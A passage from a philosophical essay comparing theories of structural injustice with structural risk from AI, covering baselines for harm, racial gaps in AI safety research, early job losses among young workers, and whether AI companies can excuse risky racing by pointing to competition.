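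The race model has the same gaps. Its payoff table would be identical for two states that had kept an arms treaty for thirty years and for two that had just broken one, though the first pair would find it much easier to believe each other's promises to be careful. Material conditions also matter, since slowing down costs more for a company that has borrowed heavily to build data centres. And a developer can fall behind only if people agree on what counts as being ahead, which in AI research is often a high score on a popular benchmark.

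## Who is harmed, and compared with what?

Structural injustice harms a group, such as low-paid tenants in Sandy's city, whose position is worse than that of others who benefit. Its members need not know each other or share anything except that position.

Writers on structural risk are usually concerned with harm to everyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn of the disempowerment of "humanity at large", and a nuclear war that neither side wanted would kill people in both countries. There are exceptions, such as the monopolies that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention, which harm customers and enrich owners. But in the dangers that get the most attention in AI safety, even the apparent winners could lose everything.

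Most victims of structural injustice are alive now, so researchers can interview them or study their records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with hospital patients. Many possible victims of gradual disempowerment have not been born, and safety researchers therefore depend more on arguments, models and forecasts. These victims are easier to treat as a single group because nobody knows who would suffer first, though this doesn't make the harm less serious.

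### The present or justice as the baseline

Calling something harmful always involves a comparison. Someone who calls a situation unjust compares it with what justice requires, so a society can be unjust even when nothing is getting worse. Sandy's city would be just as unjust if its housing shortage had stayed the same for fifty years. Someone who warns of a risk, by contrast, usually compares a possible future with the present and wants to keep things from getting worse.

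Kulveit and colleagues start from the present, first claiming that large social systems are now "fairly aligned" with what people want. In a footnote, they say they do not mean that these systems satisfy everyone or work in every instance, and they decline to argue "whether or not these systems are ethical or just".

They acknowledge that markets have supported many exchanges that people now find repugnant, and that human demand still sustains a widespread trafficking industry. Their argument depends only on the premise that people have something to lose, which a reader can accept while thinking the present deeply unjust.

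But the footnote also defines alignment as how far a system satisfies what humans want, "individually or collectively", and the two can differ. If nine in ten families in a city live where they want to, the housing market satisfies most people's wishes, but the tenth family may still be homeless. "Fairly aligned" could be an accurate description of the city as a whole even if it is badly wrong about Sandy's situation.

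An invented example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a city has two equally large groups, owners and tenants, whose influence over its decisions can be measured in units. Owners have 8 units and tenants have 2, while justice would require 5 each. AI systems then take over half of the decisions, and each group loses half of its influence.

| | Owners | Tenants |
|---|---|---|
| Influence before | 8 | 2 |
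| Influence after | 4 | 1 |
| Loss compared with before | 4 | 1 |
| Shortfall from justice before | 0 | 3 |
| Shortfall from justice after | 1 | 4 |

The owners are the main victims if harm is measured against the present, since they bear four-fifths of the total loss. The tenants have four-fifths of the total shortfall from what justice requires, so they are the main victims by that baseline. The two baselines also set different goals. A policy that reversed every effect of AI would eliminate the loss but leave the tenants 3 units short, as they were at the start.

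People who measure harm only against the present may treat an unjust arrangement as the thing to protect. People who ask only whether a society is just get the same answer before and after AI arrives, even though the society is clearly worse afterward. To see the difference, they have to ask how far it falls short of justice and whether anyone could still repair it. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible, which would make it worse than an injustice of the same size that later generations could correct.

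Kulveit and colleagues sometimes use a third baseline, what people could have achieved, which makes the contrast less clear. If people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy, nobody's standard of living has fallen compared with the present. Kulveit and colleagues still call this an enormous loss, because people could have done so much more with the economy's resources. Galtung's definition of violence also compares people's lives with what they could have been, but he applied it to people who were already dying of preventable diseases, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think mainly of a future that humanity might never reach.

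### Who had the influence to lose?

An obvious objection from AI ethics is that many people never had the influence that AI is supposed to take away. A tenant who can't stop a developer from converting her building may reasonably ask what she would lose if an AI system made the decision instead. To people in her position, a warning that humanity might lose control of its institutions can sound like a warning that the powerful might lose influence that everyone else already lacks.

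The objection is strongest against the idea that being needed protects people. Atlantic slavery lasted for more than three centuries, although plantations depended on the work of the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past systems have produced abhorrent results, including genocide. They reply that all of these systems still relied on people, so people kept some influence and a system that failed to meet basic human needs would eventually collapse. AI could remove even these limits. Still, several generations may live and die before a system collapses, and a system can depend on people in general while treating one group as replaceable.

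Some people already live without the protection of being needed at work, such as those whose disabilities prevent them from working. How well they live depends largely on their families, their savings and the state. Their experience varies a great deal between countries, and it is evidence of what might happen to everyone else. The evidence is imperfect because the taxes that pay for their support come largely from people who work.

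Even if the objection is right about the past, a general loss can still matter to the people with the least influence. In the invented city, the tenants lose only 1 unit, but that is half of what they had. Losing it might mean they can no longer delay an eviction by organising a rent strike.

The tools at risk include several that disadvantaged groups have relied on. Kulveit and colleagues list strikes, boycotts and the choice of employer among the ways people deliberately steer the economy. These work because companies need workers and customers. In 1955 and 1956, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, few of whom could vote, refused for over a year to ride the city's segregated buses. A court case ended the segregation, but the boycott put heavy pressure on a bus company that depended on the boycotters' fares. A company with AI workers and mostly corporate customers would be much less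 vulnerable to a strike or boycott.

Poorer people would also have less to fall back on if AI businesses bid up the price of land and energy, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Renters would feel this sooner than homeowners.

This answer is more likely to be right about influence than about income. If AI made a country much richer and its government shared the gains, people who are now homeless could end up far better off, even as everyone lost influence. A homeless person might reasonably accept that trade. Young would still call the result domination, but it would be odd to say that the worst-off had simply been harmed.

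### Race in AI safety research

A more radical criticism is that "humanity" in AI safety does not mean everyone. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, take this argument from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican writer and theorist. Wynter argues that the modern West came to treat the white bourgeois man as if he were the human being in general, which she calls the "overrepresentation" of Man. In her account, this allowed colonisers and slaveholders to class Black and Indigenous people as less than human.

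Silva and Oduro think AI safety repeats the pattern by treating some harms as catastrophes and others merely as bias. They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who replied to a question about present dangers such as biometric surveillance that other issues would "cease to even matter" once everyone was extinct. On Wynter's account, racism against Black people has itself been a catastrophe, causing mass death over centuries, so a field that leaves it out has not ranked harms by size alone.

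To test the argument, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three ethics. One language model sorted the papers by main subject, and a second examined the candidates in more detail. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Silva and Oduro also said in advance which results would count against their argument. Their prediction about evidence, for example, would have failed if safety papers had studied people and deployed systems about as often as ethics papers did.

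| Share of papers | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Use data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Use audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, 6 of them incidentally, and none names Black or African-diaspora communities. Ethics papers rarely name Black communities either; only 77, or 1.8%, do. Meanwhile, safety research grew from 0.5% of all accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics research.

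The gap between 11% and 78% overstates the difference. Silva and Oduro define AI ethics as research on harms that AI causes to people and groups, so one would expect most ethics papers to mention such harms. Their coding rules also say that catastrophic risk alone does not count as a harm to people, so an abstract about preventing human extinction could be coded as mentioning no harm to anyone. This rule makes sense for a study of harms to particular groups, but it builds the difference between the two kinds of victim into the measurement.

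Silva and Oduro raise a related problem. Their definitions place research on social bias in language models under ethics unless a paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. The finding that research on race belongs to ethics is therefore "partly true by construction", and they say they do not rest their argument on it. They rely instead on three measures that they consider independent of how they sorted the papers: how often safety papers discuss race, which terms authors use for racial harm, and where research on race appears.

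The first of these is less independent than the study suggests. If the definitions classify most papers on bias as ethics, few papers that mention race will be classified as safety. The other two are better evidence. Of 254 papers that focus on race, only 3 describe the harm in safety terms, and 55% appeared at the three ethics conferences, which publish 2.5% of all the papers. Several of the 254 found that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, harmed speakers of African American English. These harms are side effects of safety measures, yet the researchers described them as ethical problems. This is probably the study's best evidence that the division follows habit as well as subject matter.

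It is weaker evidence for Wynter's explanation. Most of the safety papers are about models and pay little attention to victims of any kind. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), attacks that test a model's defences, and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers, and 37% of the safety abstracts describe no harm at all. Only 28 papers are mainly about the catastrophic risks that supposedly crowd out racism, namely control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. A field that mostly does technical work on models would produce these figures whatever its members thought about race. Silva and Oduro also trace AI safety's ideas to the eugenics movement, following earlier work by Gebru and Torres, but counting words in abstracts cannot test that claim.

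The study provides little evidence about structural risk in particular. Only 19 of the safety papers are mainly about the safety of several AI systems together, and the collection leaves out the preprints, forum posts and company reports where much of the debate about structural risk takes place. The sorting is also uncertain in places. When a second model repeated the checks, Cohen's kappa was 0.46 for whether safety or ethics was central to a paper and 0.91 for whether a paper named Black communities.

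Company policies make the criticism more important in practice. Leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities would require them to add safeguards or hold back a model. Silva and Oduro report that these frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no trigger for racial or other discrimination. The two exceptions are NVIDIA's framework, under which "unlawful discrimination at scale" leads to a compulsory review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's, which covers harm from ordinary, non-malicious use, including discriminatory outcomes.

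A company may deal with discrimination under other policies, so leaving it out of a safety framework doesn't prove that the company ignores it. But when it is left out, evidence of serious discrimination would not automatically trigger the measures that the framework reserves for catastrophes. The exceptions show that a developer can include both kinds of harm in one document.

### Who loses work first?

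Harms that safety researchers describe as threats to everyone can reach some people much earlier than others. Gradual disempowerment, for example, depends largely on AI replacing human work, and the first signs of any such change in employment are very uneven.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the American payroll company ADP. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month from January 2021 to June 2026. They divided occupations into five groups by how easily AI could do the work and followed employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

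Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and employment in even the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in each category at the start, there would now be 89 in the first and 110 in the second, so they say that young workers' employment in exposed jobs is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other jobs. They found no comparable gap for experienced workers.

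Here too, the size of the loss depends on the baseline. Young people's employment in exposed occupations has fallen 11% since November 2022 and is 19% behind that of their peers in other occupations. Neither figure measures injustice. Some of these young people may have found equally good work elsewhere, and employment across the whole age group was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Where they use it more to support their own work, employment is flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. This may be because AI is better at what people learn from textbooks, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, than at what they learn from years of practice. If so, AI could make senior workers more valuable while removing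 the junior jobs in which others would gain that experience.

Young workers would also struggle to live on capital, which some economists hope will support people if wages disappear. Someone who has worked for thirty years may have a house and a pension, while a 23-year-old who cannot find a first job has had little chance to acquire either.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for each occupation's education requirements. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which over-represent large firms. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, and it remains when they exclude technology companies and computing jobs. AI is a plausible partial cause, but nobody yet knows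 how much of the gap it explains.

Evidence from other countries is mixed:

- **France:** Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. The French Treasury, DG Trésor, also sees a slowdown in young people's employment but says existing studies cannot determine AI's overall effect.
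- **Canada:** Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later Statistics Canada study, which CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026) describes, concluded that AI is not necessarily why young people are struggling to find work. The Bank of Canada did find that unemployed people have had more trouble getting highly exposed jobs, but it measured the change from 2019, three years before ChatGPT.
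- **United Kingdom:** A review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research mentions negative effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in both Britain and the United States, starting in 2022.

The French and American studies agree that any early effect of AI falls on people trying to get hired, while those with jobs mostly keep them. This harm is hard to see because applicants who get no reply cannot tell whether AI had anything to do with it, whereas dismissed workers know who dismissed them.

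Harm may differ by gender as well as age. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that women are more exposed to AI on average. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l'IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that women in France make up nearly 63% of the roughly 4.5 million most exposed employees, compared with 49.5% of all employees. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff are at the top of the list.

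Exposure means only that AI could do or assist with many of a job's tasks, so these figures do not show that women are losing more work. The effect on each person will also depend on what she can do next. Brookings cites research by Manning and Aguirre that separates how exposed groups are from how well they could adapt if they lost their jobs. Two secretaries may be equally exposed, but one who has savings and lives near other employers can afford to search for months, while one who lives as Sandy does may lose her home before she finds a new job.

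## If no one is at fault, is it still a wrong, and who must act?

A tenant whose landlord cheats her out of her home has someone to resent. Young says that Sandy has also suffered a moral wrong, even though her landlord and agent treated her decently. The difference between a wrong and a misfortune usually matters to the people affected, because resentment and righteous anger make sense after a wrong, while someone who was merely unlucky can hope for sympathy and perhaps help.

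### Estlund's culprit problem

Estlund asks what could justify such anger when nobody has done anything wrong. People sometimes get angry at a stone after stubbing a toe on it, but the stone hasn't wronged them, so the anger is a kind of mistake. He thinks anyone who calls a situation structurally unjust has three options, each with its own difficulty:

1. Find culprits after all. This explains the wrong, but it may exclude cases in which everyone behaved well.
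2. Explain how there can be a wrong, and grounds for resentment, without any culprits.
3. Accept that the situation is bad but wrongs nobody. Its victims would then have no more reason for resentment than the victims of a storm.

His main argument against a wrong without culprits uses an imaginary town called Plainville, where the police keep stronger residents from robbing weaker ones. A hurricane destroys the police force, and nobody can replace it for several years. Stronger residents can now rob weaker ones without fear of punishment, whether or not they choose to. On the political philosopher Philip Pettit's influential account, this already counts as domination, because some people can interfere with others and get away with it. But the weaker residents have nobody to resent for their position, because a hurricane caused it.

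The same can happen with patterns in how people act. Suppose some employers tend to hire men and others tend to hire women, so that equal numbers of men and women are hired. Then a pandemic happens to kill mostly the employers who tend to hire women. Employers as a whole now favour men, though no surviving employer has changed.

Estlund concludes that any social pattern, described without its causes, could in principle have come about naturally. Natural causes don't justify resentment, so the pattern alone can't either. If resentment is justified, it must be because of how the pattern arose. He does not assume that this has to involve somebody's guilt, an assumption that would simply contradict Young.

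Young could reply that her definition already excludes hurricanes, because it refers to social processes. That is true, but it doesn't explain why social causes should matter so much if everyone involved was blameless.

Estlund also thinks Young stops looking for culprits too early. Young finds Sandy's landlord and agent innocent but says much less about officials, lobbyists and voters. People can be to blame for carelessness, for things they failed to do, and for harm that occurs long after they die. If a builder ignored the safety code forty years ago and the building collapses today, he has wronged the people inside. Much present racial inequality has a similar history. Estlund leaves open whether culprits of this kind can account for every convincing case.

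As Collins explains in *Rage Against the Machine*, he presents the problem as a dilemma in the version that *Ethics* published in 2024. If injustice requires culprits, many of the cases people care about don't count as injustices. If it doesn't, the victims' resentment seems to have no basis. In one of his examples, a patient will die without an operation. Dr Slice can cut but not patch, Dr Patch can patch but not cut, and neither is willing to take part. Neither step helps without the other, so each doctor's refusal excuses the other's. The patient dies and both doctors have a bad attitude, but on this view neither acts wrongly.

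### Can people resent a structure?

Collins defends the idea of a wrong without culprits. She thinks Estlund treats a structure as a state of affairs that is separable from its causes. In her view, a structure is a lasting object made up of people in related positions, like a machine made of parts, and it can survive the replacement of any of those people.

She then distinguishes the target of anger from its audience. A woman may direct her anger at patriarchy, but the people who hear it are those whose choices keep patriarchy going. Most of them have too few alternatives to deserve individual blame, but the anger can still change what they notice and understand, which is a large part of what blame is for. They can also answer for the structure, as a head of government does by apologising for something the state did centuries ago. Anger at a hurricane can't have these effects because a hurricane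 isn't made up of people who could respond.

Collins explains well why anger at patriarchy is unlike anger at a stone. The comparison with apologies is weaker, because a state has officials who can speak for it and a housing market does not. A critic might also say she has shown that the anger is useful but not that anyone or anything deserves it. She replies that she counts only the good effects of anger that belong to the purpose of blame. That will satisfy people who think blame's purpose justifies it, but probably not those who think a target must first have done something wrong.

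In *Is Purely Structural Wrong an Illusion?*, Estlund (2025) explains the anger differently. Inequalities without culprits often look just like the results of favouritism, so people sense a wrongdoer even when there is none, much as someone can feel in danger on a ledge they know is safe. If he is right, the strong impression that such inequalities are wrong isn't good evidence that they are.

### Why the problem matters less for structural risk

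Someone who studies structural risk can accept Estlund's third option and give up almost nothing, because a structural risk need only be bad. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test does not involve resentment. If two governments stumbled into a nuclear war, each acting reasonably on what it knew, the war would be a catastrophe even if nobody was to blame. People would have just as much reason to prevent an asteroid strike that killed as many.

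The same concession changes what "structural injustice" means. If Sandy is only unlucky, others may still have a duty to help her, but she has no complaint against her society and it has nothing to apologise for. Estlund thinks many political uses of the idea would then need revising, because people who speak of structural racism usually mean that it wrongs someone.

A structural risk can also be a wrong. Someone who exposes strangers to a serious danger without their consent may wrong them even if no harm results. And if Collins is right, people could resent an AI race as well as fear it. A race consists of people in related positions, such as leaders, challengers, investors and regulators, and it continues when individuals leave. But unlike an injustice, a structural risk doesn't have to wrong anyone.

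### Young's social connection model

Whether something is a wrong doesn't settle who should address it. Estlund points out that "responsible" can mean that a person caused a problem, is to blame for it or has a duty to fix it. People have a duty to help the victims of a hurricane, though nobody caused it. For the same reason, a duty to improve Sandy's housing market can't show that the market is unjust. The market would have to be unjust before anyone failed in that duty.

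Young was mainly interested in the duty to fix injustice. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model, familiar from law and everyday morality, traces a harm to the people who caused it in order to punish them or make them pay compensation. Under the social connection model, everyone whose actions help keep an unjust process going shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. This duty concerns the future, and people can usually carry it out only by acting with others.

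Her main example is clothing. A shopper who buys a cheap shirt does not run the factory where people work long hours for very low pay, but purchases like hers help keep such factories in business. The model supplements liability, so a factory owner who cheats his workers is still at fault.

Young gives four grounds for deciding how much different people should do, and what:

| Ground | What to ask | In the clothing industry |
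|---|---|---|
| Power | Who can influence the process? | Large retailers more than single shoppers |
| Privilege | Who benefits, and could change without much hardship? | Shoppers who can easily afford to pay more |
| Interest | Who has most to gain from change? | The workers themselves |
| Collective ability | Who already belongs to a group that can act? | Members of unions, churches and student groups |

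The third row means that victims share the duty, because, Young argues, outsiders who try to help without them may misunderstand the problem or make it worse. The grounds can also apply to different people. A garment worker has strong reasons to want change but little power to achieve it alone, while a retailer with a great deal of power may want things to stay as they are.

These grounds are more useful for choosing what to do than for calculating how much each person owes. Young did not mean them as a formula for sharing out guilt. In a passage from her last book that Browne quotes, she writes that we all bear the responsibility personally but "should not try to divide and measure" it.

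Several critics doubt that Young can separate responsibility from blame. Martha Nussbaum argued that someone who ought to act and doesn't has done something wrong once the time for acting has passed. Robert Goodin and Christian Barry, whose objections Gentile summarises in *Structural injustice in contemporary political theory* (2024), ask why people would take on a duty if they knew nobody would blame them for neglecting it. They also suspect that Young's reasons for not blaming people for the past would equally excuse them from duties about the future.

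Browne answers Nussbaum with the example of Rosa, who rents a house in London because she works there. Her renting adds slightly to the demand that prices other people out, and she probably contributes in similar ways to thousands of other injustices. If she were at fault for each one she did nothing about, everyone would be at fault for almost everything. Browne suggests that Rosa has an "imperfect" responsibility, meaning she must do something but can decide what and how much.

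This is a good defence of Rosa, but Nussbaum still seems right about someone who never does anything for any cause. The defence is also much weaker for people with a lot of power over one particular problem. A housing minister can't excuse years of inaction on rents by pointing to thousands of other injustices.

### Agents with room to act

McKeown thinks powerful agents are the most important part of an account of structural injustice, and that Young says too little about them. In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's volume, she argues that structures penalize some actions and reward others but do not determine what anyone does. Powerful agents have more "elbow room", a phrase she takes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A landlord can ask for less rent than the market allows. His power over tenants also depends on the courts, police and governments that enforce his rights, any of which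 could act differently.

Her evidence that housing problems are avoidable comes from the sociologist Matthew Desmond. In American housing courts, 90% of landlords have a lawyer, but only 10% of tenants do. A programme that gave families in the South Bronx legal aid between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86% of cases. The result shows that a fairly small change in policy can keep many people in their homes, although legal aid doesn't add flats to a city that is short of them.

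McKeown calls a structural injustice "pure" if nobody intended it, could foresee it or can remedy it, and she doubts that any real injustice fits this description. Her best candidate is climate change, because ending it may require a different economic system. But she thinks governments and fossil fuel companies could do much more even about that.

McKeown's example of a deliberate injustice is sweatshop labour. She argues that multinational clothing companies lobby governments, write weak standards for their own industry and manipulate consumers to keep labour cheap. A company perpetuates an injustice deliberately only if it both benefits from the injustice and acts to keep it going. Such efforts can deserve blame even if they fail. McKeown therefore holds powerful agents morally responsible for avoidable and deliberate injustices, whereas Young would have given them only a duty to help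 bring about change, without blaming them.

Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, complains that McKeown does more to explain "structural" than "injustice". McKeown's three types of structural injustice do depend mostly on what agents intended, could foresee and could do. This is useful for a comparison with AI safety, because we can ask the same things about a danger that threatens everyone equally.

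The legal scholar Virginia Mantouvalou looks for responsibility in the state's rules. Her chapter in the same volume describes the real case of Marcell, a 26-year-old father who cleaned for an employment agency in Newcastle. In 2015 he worked fifteen hours a week and took home £420 a month. He wanted to become a security officer, but the compulsory licence cost £220, more than half a month's pay. When he later worked more hours, he lost help with his rent and felt worse off. He lived on noodles for five months to save for a carpet so that his son could visit.

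As in Sandy's case, nobody seems to have broken the law. But Mantouvalou names particular rules that left Marcell open to exploitation. British courts have often held that agency workers have no employment rights against the organisation where they work. In one leading case, a woman who had worked for a London council through an agency for three years lost her place when she fell ill, and the court decided she had no claim against the council. Under the Welfare Reform Act 2012, people who refuse such work can lose their benefits. Mantouvalou says only that Marcell may have taken his job under this pressure. The pressure is clearer in her example on the Blog of the APA, where Toni wants to leave agency work but has to apply for more of it to keep her benefits.

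Mantouvalou calls this "state-mediated" injustice. The rules have respectable aims, such as a flexible labour market, and she doesn't need to prove that anyone meant to harm workers. She borrows the European Court of Human Rights' test of whether the authorities knew or ought to have known of the danger. She argues that the state becomes responsible when a specific rule leads to a widespread pattern of exploitation, which is her answer to the objection that a few bad employers will abuse any law. She adds that a legislature which helped create the pattern can also change it.

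### Browne's defence of untraceability

Browne would say that McKeown and Mantouvalou have found injustices with traceable causes, and that someone is at fault for them. She reserves "structural" for harm that nobody can trace to particular agents. Her reason is political, since people who think that only traceable harm is unjust will dismiss the rest as misfortune and do nothing about it.

The philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni tests this view with an example adapted from Derek Parfit. Fifty million people each have a switch that turns on their home lights and sends a tiny current to a torture machine. No single switch makes a difference the victim can feel, but together they cause severe pain. Sangiovanni thinks people who know this and don't care are treating the victim as an inferior, even if they are unsure exactly how their own actions contribute.

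Browne replies that the wires make these people easy to trace, and that they could get together and rewire their lights. Rosa's rent, by contrast, can't be traced to a particular person's homelessness, and she can't stop taking part in the housing market without giving up an ordinary life.

Barry and Macdonald offer a simpler case, in which ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car. Any five of them could have moved it, so nobody's push was necessary. Browne agrees that all ten are liable. The damage passes Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test, because it would have happened without any one of the ten, even though they are all at fault. The same is true of a traffic jam in which every driver knowingly blocks a junction.

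Browne also thinks that a harm can move from one category to the other. The broadcaster David Attenborough has said that fifty years ago people did not know they were changing the climate. Scientists have since traced the damage, and societies can turn that knowledge into moral expectations and then into laws. Harms can also move in the other direction, and Browne mentions that handing decisions to deep neural networks, whose workings are hard to follow, may make harm less traceable.

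Browne's disagreement with McKeown is partly about words, since both would blame a government that knowingly makes people homeless. But McKeown would first look for those with the power to change things, while Browne doesn't want reform to wait until they are found.

### Accident, misuse and negligence

People in AI safety have had a similar argument about whether structural explanations excuse the powerful too easily. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* (January 2023), the AI researcher David Krueger objected to sorting existential risks from AI into accidents and misuse. To him, "accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm, and "misuse" suggests that someone wanted it. He thinks the most likely culprits know about the danger and accept some of it in exchange for a large personal benefit, without wanting to cause harm.

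Krueger therefore expects reckless and negligent use of AI, and adds in the comments that "a known side-effect is not an accident." He also thinks most existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He sees the two claims as consistent, because competition helps explain people's negligence but does not excuse it.

Rohin Shah understood "accident" and "structural" almost the opposite way. He pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" suggested that nobody in particular was in the wrong. He agreed that "accident" can imply a lack of blame when the subject isn't the release of a product.

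Krueger called this a good point and accepted that there was a rhetorical case against the word "structural". But he still thought it often described reality better. He feared that without it, people would conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and would overlook the incentives that push them to be less careful.

Other commenters suggested different words, but these had problems too. Rob Bensinger doubted that "recklessness" would help, because a researcher who doesn't feel reckless would assume the warning was meant for someone else. Steven Byrnes wanted to keep "accident" for anything an AI system does that its designers didn't want, however careless they were. He agreed that this definition leaves out some cases, such as a war in which AI systems on both sides follow orders and everyone dies in the crossfire.

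Shah and Krueger agree about Boeing, and much of their dispute is about what the words suggest. Krueger's more important point is that explaining someone's incentives doesn't settle whether they are to blame. Estlund criticises Young on similar grounds. In an essay on Hurricane Katrina, Young lists negligence, sloppiness and indifference among the sources of harm that people miss when they look for malicious culprits. Estlund replies that people can be to blame for all of these.

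### Can an AI company plead competition?

Suppose an AI company says it would like to move more slowly but competition prevents it. In McKeown's terms, it is claiming that the danger is pure. The company probably doesn't intend a disaster, but it can hardly call one unforeseeable when company leaders and more than a thousand employees have publicly warned about the race. Its defence therefore depends on whether it could do anything to reduce the danger.

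Acting alone, it could do something, though perhaps not much. Imagine five developers that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is:

1 − 0.9⁵ = about 41%

If one developer removes its own risk completely, the chance becomes:

1 − 0.9⁴ = about 34%

By being cautious, one company has removed about a sixth of the danger. The benefit would disappear only if its caution led the other four to take enough extra risk to raise each one's chance of disaster from 10% to about 12.3%. A company that cites competition as a reason not to be cautious is in effect predicting that its rivals would react at least that strongly, and it should be able to explain why.

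These numbers are invented, and the forecasts of Anthropic's six-week delay suggest that a short pause may gain very little time. But a company can also be cautious by testing its models more thoroughly or protecting them better from theft. Some of these measures barely slow it down, so competition is a poor excuse for leaving them out.

A better defence is Amodei's "race to the top", in which a cautious company leads by example. But a company that profits from staying near the front has an incentive to believe this, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence.

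The company is also part of the competition it complains about. Marin argues in *Structural Responsibility* that discussions of structural injustice too often treat structures simply as constraints on what people do. When a developer releases a model early to keep up with its rivals, it gives them a reason to hurry too.

The company could achieve much more by acting with others. It could ask for laws that bind all its competitors, help develop ways to check that everyone complies, or promise to slow down if the others do. Competition law may prevent rivals from privately agreeing to slow down, but they can still ask a government to require a slowdown.

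In Estlund's example of two doctors, each doctor's refusal excuses the other's only because neither will take part. If Dr Patch publicly agreed to operate, Dr Slice would lose his excuse. Similarly, a developer that makes a credible conditional promise weakens its rivals' excuses, while refusing to make one raises doubts about the developer's own excuse. Amodei's call for a legal waiting period is some evidence of willingness to take part, since the rule would bind Anthropic too. Support for a specific law that burdened the company would be stronger evidence.

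A leading developer may also benefit from the race, since being ahead can attract investment, customers and talented staff. As with McKeown's clothing companies, this doesn't make the danger deliberate unless the company also works to keep the race going. The clearest sign of that would be lobbying against a fair rule that applied equally to all its competitors, because such a rule would remove the disadvantage that the company says prevents it from being careful. A company might still have honest objections, for instance that a bill is badly written or leaves foreign rivals free to race ahead. One could then ask what it proposes instead.

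McKeown's types classify injustices, not companies, and a single race can include companies in different positions. One might take every precaution it can and campaign unsuccessfully for binding rules. For that company, the danger is close to McKeown's pure type. Another might understand the danger, have influence with ministers and do nothing, which makes its share of the danger avoidable. A third might be ahead and fight any rule that could slow it down. All three could truthfully say they are under competitive pressure, but they would not be equally to blame.

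Young's four grounds extend the duty to act well beyond the companies. Investors and chip suppliers have power over the pace of AI development, and highly paid engineers can often afford to change jobs. The public has the strongest interest in avoiding a disaster. The employees who signed the July 2026 statement used their collective ability.

Governments probably have the most freedom to act, at least within their own borders. By Mantouvalou's standard, a government has helped to create the pressure that companies cite in their defence if it pays them to develop AI quickly for national security, sets no binding limits, and knows or ought to know the danger. Other governments may put pressure on it too, but it can still decide what to require from domestic developers and what to offer rival countries.

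## Do the two diagnoses call for different remedies?

If no single developer can end a race, the natural remedy is to change what all of them do at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this is often the best way to reduce a structural risk, and sometimes the only way. Inside a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can do it through regulation and liability rules that bind every company. The biggest obstacle there tends to be regulators' lack of money and expertise.

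Between countries, governments have to create the norms and institutions themselves. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think this takes a shared view of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means of checking whether anyone crosses them, and enough political power to make punishment credible, and even then it may fail.

The invented race between two developers shows why checking and punishment matter. Going fast earned each developer 1 more than being careful, whatever its rival did. If a regulator fines any developer 1.5 for going fast, each does better by being careful, and they get 3 each instead of 2. But if inspectors catch only half of all offenders, the expected fine is 0.75, and both go fast again. The regulator would have to raise the fine above 2 to deter them.

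Both developers would vote for a fine that worked, because both would end up better off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe base their hope on this kind of mutual gain. They think leaders who see each other as competitors can still cooperate once they realise they share the danger. They cite as precedents the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

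### How well does the Montreal Protocol fit?

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. CFCs spread around the world from wherever they are released, so no country could protect the ozone above it by acting alone. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve the use of the main CFCs in industrial countries by the end of the century, and they later tightened this to a complete phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the agreement.

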